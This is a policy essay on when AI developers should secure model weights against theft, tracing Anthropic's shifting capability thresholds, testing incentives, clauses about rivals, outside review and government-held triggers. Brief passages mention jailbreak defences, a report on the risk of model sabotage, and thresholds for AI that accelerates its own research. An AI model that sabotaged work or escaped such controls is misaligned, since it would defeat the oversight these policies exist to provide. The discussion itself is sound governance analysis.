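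The strength of this objection depends on which model the developer is protecting. It is nearly decisive for a model that open rivals have already matched, at least in biology. But if GPT-5.5's score on the pathogen questions can be compared with later scores, no open model had matched it seven months after SecureBio tested it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that was not available elsewhere. Weight security is most valuable for the newest models, in the months before anyone has had time to run a long trial on them, when developers have to act while still unsure what the models can do.

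Similar scores also don't establish that two models help people equally. Two models that score 60% and 64% on a question-based test may differ greatly in their usefulness to an attacker who needs an agent to work reliably for weeks. Such tests cannot show that an open model is an adequate substitute for a closed one, for the same reason that they cannot show that a closed model is dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists the marginal risk of open models as an unresolved question, including whether they add anything to published sequences and search tools.

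If every developer accepts the marginal argument, they can all leave their weights exposed even though all would gain if everyone protected them. Suppose ten companies hold equally capable models, none of them public. Each can correctly say that securing its own weights achieves little while the other nine models are easy to steal, so all ten stay exposed. Anthropic therefore reports both marginal risk, which is what its own models add to the risk from other developers' models, and absolute risk, which is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. In February 2026 it judged both very low for known weapons.

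Considering absolute risk stops companies from excusing themselves by pointing to each other. It does not help once an equally capable model is public, because no agreement among the ten companies could withdraw it. A developer may still have other reasons to guard its weights, such as trade secrets or the model's hacking ability, but doubt about biological weapons no longer justifies it.

### When the trigger is sound

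Failure to rule out a danger is a good reason to secure a model's weights if the security costs little compared with the loss it might prevent, and if a harmless model had a fair chance of passing the tests. The developer should work out in advance how likely the danger must be to justify the security, and publish that threshold or at least the reasoning behind it. Rough numbers are enough. With inputs as uncertain as Righetti's, a threshold of 8% could as well be 2% or 30%, but a developer that has to defend it cannot use the word "sufficiently" to justify whatever decision it likes.

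The standard must also be able to stop a useful share of the people who would want to steal the model. If the doubt is about whether the model could help well-funded weapons teams, r is close to zero, because ASL-3 does not cover their most likely backers. The developer then pays for a precaution that leaves most of the danger in place.

A developer should date its comparison with open-weight models and repeat it every few months, retraining the open models the way a thief would retrain stolen weights. Once an open model matches the protected model's biological capability, biology is no longer a reason to secure the protected model's weights. The developer can then drop the security it adopted for that reason, without waiting for a laboratory trial to prove the model harmless.

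Opus 4 met most of these conditions in May 2025. Anthropic had already prepared the security, so adding one model to it cost relatively little. Anthropic's tests could still separate models, since it left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, and the attackers it named were plausible sources of a leak. However, it had not compared Opus 4 with retrained open models, and it published no estimate of the chance of theft or the cost of the security. Eighteen months later, the question-based tests no longer separate capable models, and open models have overtaken at least one model that OpenAI protected in 2025. The trigger now has to be justified separately for each model, and the case for it is strongest for models clearly ahead of anything the public can download.

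## How the trigger changes what developers have reason to do

The expected-cost rule assumes developers only want to make the right decision, but they also write the thresholds, pay for the tests and lose money when a release is delayed. Requiring stronger weight security whenever dangerous capability cannot be ruled out therefore changes what they gain by preparing, testing or admitting a danger.

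### Preparing early

Anthropic's old policy required the ASL-3 protections for any model in which the company could not rule out dangerous capability. If those protections were not ready, the company stood to lose months of sales, so it had good reason to build them early. Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function" and counts it among the policy's successes. It says it developed better classifiers to comply, and that it managed the ASL-3 safeguards on its own "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

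Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy and has defended it publicly, describes how this worked inside the company. Engineers had to build the classifier guards into production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the guards blocked, and get cloud partners to run the same guards. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about the danger, but they cooperated because the company had published the goal and its leadership backed it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's systems would not otherwise have become so resistant to jailbreaks, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

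Karnofsky's view of the policy's effect on weight security is more mixed. He thinks it led Anthropic to build up its security team faster, but also focused attention on a few measures, especially the limits on outgoing data. He considers those a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected less exciting improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it had to stop technical employees with authorised access to the weights, a group Anthropic excluded from the requirement in May 2025. Karnofsky thinks the company probably meets the standard with that exclusion, even without the limits on outgoing data.

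This evidence comes from people inside Anthropic, and nobody can observe what would have happened in 2025 without the policy. OpenAI had no written rule for doubtful cases, but it still put comparable safeguards on ChatGPT agent two months after Anthropic protected Opus 4. Fear of misuse, or Anthropic's example, may have been enough to prompt this.

The incentive stopped working at the next level, ASL-4. Staff generally understood ASL-4 to mean security against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to reach it in time without pausing development or coming close to a pause. That left long shots and ordinary gradual improvement, and the urgency that had driven work on ASL-3 disappeared. He concluded that a goal motivates people only when they believe they can reach it.

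Anthropic's replacement is its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public, non-binding goals. One, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this in October, almost three months early. The first stage of its project to protect the weights by isolating its networks slipped by four months. Two goals are too few to judge how well non-binding goals work, but weight security was again harder to advance.

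### Testing less

If a developer must apply costly protections whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it has a reason to test well, because a good test may show that the protections aren't required. That reason disappears once the protections apply by default. Anthropic now reserves its uplift trials for models below its frontier, where the results can still affect which protections a model gets.

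Suppose, with invented figures, that securing a model costs $20 million a year, a laboratory trial costs $3 million, and the trial has a one-in-ten chance of ruling out the dangerous capability. If a good result let the developer drop the security for a full year, the expected saving would be 0.1 × $20 million, or $2 million, which is less than the trial costs. If the trial takes eight months and a new model replaces the old one after twelve, only four months of savings remain, and the expected saving falls to about $0.7 million. If the developer would keep the security in place whatever the result, the trial saves it nothing.

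Anthropic nevertheless supported a large laboratory trial after it had protected Opus 4. It wanted to know whether the risk was high, and either result would have helped it argue with others. The trial is some evidence that a default does not end testing altogether, but it is one study by a company that was doing well. A developer short of money would find such a study easy to cut.

Developers may also rush tests that must finish before a release. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the policy of October 2024, warned that such tests encourage this because they are costly and delay deployment. Anthropic's own review that month partly supports the warning. It found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It also found that testing every three months had pushed its teams towards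 frequent tests at the expense of better ones, so Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months. Hurried testing is dangerous under any rule because a badly tested model looks weaker than it is, and only a low score lets a developer leave the old protections in place.

Most of the testing effort has moved up to the next threshold, where an unwelcome answer costs much more.

### Moving the line when the next level is expensive

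In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had not done so when it applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4. A spokesperson told the publication that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic's public changelog also records that the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level in advance, reasoning that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It made this change in March 2025, less than two months before the commitment would have come due with the release of Opus 4.

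By early 2026 the missing definition mattered. Karnofsky writes that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have badly damaged the company and, he thought, done the public little good. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. His admission is good evidence that the pressure existed, because he had no reason to invent it, but much weaker evidence about whether it affected the findings. GovAI describes the same perverse incentive as one of the main justifications for the rewrite.

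In February 2026, Anthropic explained why it turned the hardest measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It said that unclear results had muddled the public case, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the requirements at the higher levels would be very hard for a single company to meet. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

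GovAI's first reaction to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause was "rather negative". It thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without also adopting the new reports. It became more favourable after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which GovAI had always thought unlikely. It could also have kept the promise and used an escape clause, which would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little to the risk from others. GovAI preferred that Anthropic admit it would not pause.

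GovAI's reasoning about honesty is persuasive, but the change still weakens weight security. Until February 2026, if Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed the next weapons threshold, it would have had to act as though the model had, which staff took to mean security against states. Since then, in the same situation, it has had to explain itself in a Risk Report.

### The novel-weapons threshold

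On 26 May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, The Next Web reports, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said the revision tracked the threat better. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company described the change in a system card as a clarification.

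A fair argument for the new wording is that the old phrase could have covered almost any capable model, since a good literature search significantly helps a team of scientists with doctorates. If such teams fail mainly because only a few hundred people in the world have the necessary expertise, the model to watch for is one that supplies it. The commentator thezvi accepts this as the main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. A team might also succeed because a model speeds up a lot of ordinary work.

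But "clarification" is too mild a word. Anthropic conceded in August that its models might give the relevant attackers significant uplift, so it could hardly have ruled them out under the old wording. The new wording therefore decided the outcome, and it came about two weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5.

Moving the threshold saved Anthropic little in direct costs, because its own plan at that point only applies ASL-3 protections more widely. But its Risk Reports must state whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching industry standard. If it had crossed this threshold, it would have had to admit that its models had reached the point where it thinks developers need roughly SL4, which it does not have. The February rewrite therefore weakened the incentive to move the threshold but did not remove it, because the company now risks embarrassment rather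 than a pause.

Thezvi takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects a laboratory to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it if the model is obviously risky but technically below it. Fable 5 fits the second case, at least for safeguards on use. He would still like companies to honour thresholds they have come to think mistaken, because advance promises are meant to constrain people who will later have reasons to rationalise.

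### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows the same pressures over a longer period. It also matters for weight security, because a thief could use a stolen model to speed up a rival AI programme.

| Date | What a model, or AI progress, had to do to meet the threshold | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2026 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Opus 4.6 does not, but this is increasingly hard to rule out |
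| 24 February 2026 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Not met |
| July 2026 | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Not met in August; research is much faster, but not twice as fast |
| 10 November 2026 | The same | Met, on the basis of expected future models |

Anthropic responded to its doubt about Opus 4.6 with a report on the risk of sabotage. Two weeks later, it removed the entry-level threshold and kept only the harder one. This changed little in practice, because Opus 4.6 already had the required security and the report covered much of what the required written case would have. But GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer commits to producing such a case. Anthropic also stopped assessing whether models crossed the entry-level threshold, the question it had found hardest to answer.

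Anthropic revised the harder threshold twice more. In April it explained that "doubling" refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a year, progress is ninefold, and doubling that pace means 81-fold progress (9 × 9) in a year. In July it added that a steady pace would not meet the threshold, even if AI tools were offsetting a slowdown from other causes. It wanted to detect the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

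According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic first warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then told them on 10 November that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had published a system card saying that Mythos 5.2 had probably not reached the threshold. The two documents are compatible because the system card concerns only that model, while the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research.

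The November finding supports Karnofsky's prediction that a company would speak more frankly once doing so had fewer consequences. Before February, a closely related threshold required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard. Now Anthropic has to pursue the goals on its Roadmap and report on them. A critic can just as fairly say that Anthropic made the admission only after removing most of the consequences. The filing is imperfect evidence for either view, since a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk it knows about.

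### Persuading rivals and governments

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it hoped that reaching a threshold would supply the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. The plan failed in what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity," because it found that its private uncertainty about whether a model had reached a threshold made "a weak external case" for others to act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine one line that a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk and late enough to persuade the world.

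A developer can sensibly pay for security if it puts the chance of danger at 8%. It cannot easily get a rival to do the same, because the tests leave the probability so uncertain that the rival can sincerely believe it is 2%. Karnofsky therefore thinks that pausing alone would have made Anthropic look alarmist and encouraged its competitors. GovAI sees more value in a pause, which it considers a credible signal because it would have been expensive. The two views differ mainly over how the public would have interpreted a pause, and there is no actual case that shows which is right.

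The precaution has influenced the law even though the danger was in doubt. Anthropic credits company frameworks, including its own, with shaping the rules in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky thinks lawmakers are much more willing to require what developers already do than what nobody has tried. On this view, activating ASL-3 showed lawmakers that a developer can afford to defend its weights against criminals, even though it did not show that the model was dangerous. It gave them no comparable example for defence against states.

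A firmer finding does not necessarily persuade people either. On 30 November 2026, three weeks after Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development. Amodei also asked Congress to legislate when he announced the pause. The next day Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

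### Clauses about competitors

A company that protects its models may fall behind rivals that do not, so developers have written exceptions and conditions about rivals into their policies.

| Policy | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | It might loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It might lower its own, while pressing the US government for regulation |
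| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its requirements if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise overall risk and stays more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | It is clearly ahead with a model that meets the AI research threshold | It must delay until it has a strong argument for safety |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All rivals with such models can make strong arguments for safety | It must match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
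| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It must make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

GovAI points out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them, but for anything beyond ASL-3 it now begins with weaker ones and raises them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Two companies that both followed the old policy would keep strong safeguards until one of them lowered its own, whereas two that both follow the new policy can start with weaker safeguards and wait indefinitely for each other to raise them.

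Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Weight security is the safeguard that rivals can observe least, because a company can test a competitor's classifiers by buying an account but cannot inspect the competitor's access controls. The clauses are therefore least likely to raise standards for weight security.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival prevents two companies that both keep their weights private from repeatedly lowering their security in response to each other, because the company with better security can drop only to just above the other's level. The condition does little to limit OpenAI when the rival publishes its weights, since almost any security is more protective than none.

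The trigger does not apply to some developers. METR found no capability thresholds in three of the twelve frameworks it compared, and companies that release open weights, such as Reflection AI with its Beam model, cannot secure weights they have already published. A developer that never tests for a dangerous capability also never has to say that it cannot rule that capability out. Karnofsky doubts better coordination would solve this, because he believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

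The competitive argument is a stronger objection to pauses than to weight security. Customers do not notice how a company guards its weights, and Anthropic put its ASL-3 standards in place without falling behind. The argument becomes serious when the goal is protecting the weights from states, because Anthropic would then have to slow its own research.

### Reputation

Caution can also help a developer recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls the result a "Race to the Top", but admits that although the leading company has the most influence over others, it also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

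Critics suspect the motive behind these warnings, because a company that says its model might help to make a weapon is also advertising how capable the model is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (using regulation to keep competitors out). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) allows that the concern may be genuine, but objects that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when it proposed a pace for the whole industry. When Amodei announced new limits in November, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's price change is weak evidence, but it gives little sign that investors expected the limits to hurt the company.

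The marketing theory only partly explains the decisions of 2025. A company that only wanted to advertise danger would have had no reason to leave Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, and would not have told the public that contractors had used its models without classifier guards for eleven months. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps, but that no rival has published anything comparable.

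Reputation is a poor incentive for weight security because it depends on what people can see. Customers notice an announcement, but few read a footnote about which insiders the standard covers. Employees can judge better. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, so recruits who ask around may learn more about its security than investors can.

### Outside reviewers

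An outside reviewer with access could counter several of these pressures, since the reviewer gains nothing from a convenient finding. METR's public review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is the best example so far. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it, because the company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. METR based its own conclusion largely on other evidence, including its tests of Opus 4.6.

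Karnofsky explains why Anthropic does not yet require such reviews for every report. A reviewer can damage a company by misjudging secret material that the company cannot discuss in public. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the organisations that could do the work and may become donors to those organisations. He concedes that the requirement should ideally start earlier than it does.

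Under version 3.4, Anthropic must arrange a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a significantly redacted report covers a model that meets the AI research threshold. The November finding may not satisfy the second condition, since Anthropic based it on models it expects to build and said Mythos 5.2 fell short. GovAI suggests the company could commit to working with reviewers in advance, which would encourage suitable organisations to form.

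Reviewers can check a finding only against a threshold that others set. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Whenever Anthropic narrows a threshold, it could partly address this by asking reviewers to list the existing models that would have met the old one.

### Rules for stepping down

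If a developer states beforehand what evidence would let it remove a protection, it has a reason to look for that evidence. It also risks less by admitting doubt, because doing so no longer commits it to keeping the protection permanently. Thezvi makes the related point that a company that can never loosen its rules will never write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending release.

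A developer could meet both demands by publishing its conditions for stepping down to a lower standard and applying any looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. Under that rule, Anthropic's May 2026 revision would not have applied to Fable 5, which the company released two weeks later. Anthropic would have had to treat the model as over the old threshold or argue openly that the old threshold was wrong.

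The earlier figures suggest that, on cost alone, rules that let developers return to a lower security standard will not lead them to resume laboratory trials unless the trials become much faster. These rules would work better with evidence that arrives quickly, such as a comparison with retrained open-weight models.

### Triggers held by government

A trigger set in law would also bind a company's rivals, and the company could not change the threshold before a launch. Amodei's November proposal has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. The last would let the government block training it considers too risky. For the speed limits, he suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

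Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. Parekh reports a wait of 14 days, and a delay of at least six weeks before the company starts the main training of its next model. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 is a rough measure of how much caution Amodei thinks one company can manage alone.

Karpf's question about who should set the pace supports this remedy, provided that someone other than the leading company writes the rules. In September, according to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's first plan. Support from the largest developers makes a law easier to pass, but it is also a reason to check whether smaller developers could comply. Anthropic recommends against burdening them unnecessarily.

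Legislators would also have to decide how to treat models whose dangerous capability can be neither shown nor ruled out. If a law applied only once a regulator had shown that a model was dangerous, it would miss all of these models, as OpenAI's written framework does. Karnofsky favours something closer to the approval of medicines, in which the developer has to make the case that the risk is low and may choose how to make it. A law could require any developer that fails to make that case to secure its weights against a named list of attackers. It would also have to cover developers who want to publish their weights. No national law can bind such developers abroad, which is why Amodei's September plan also called for coordination with China.
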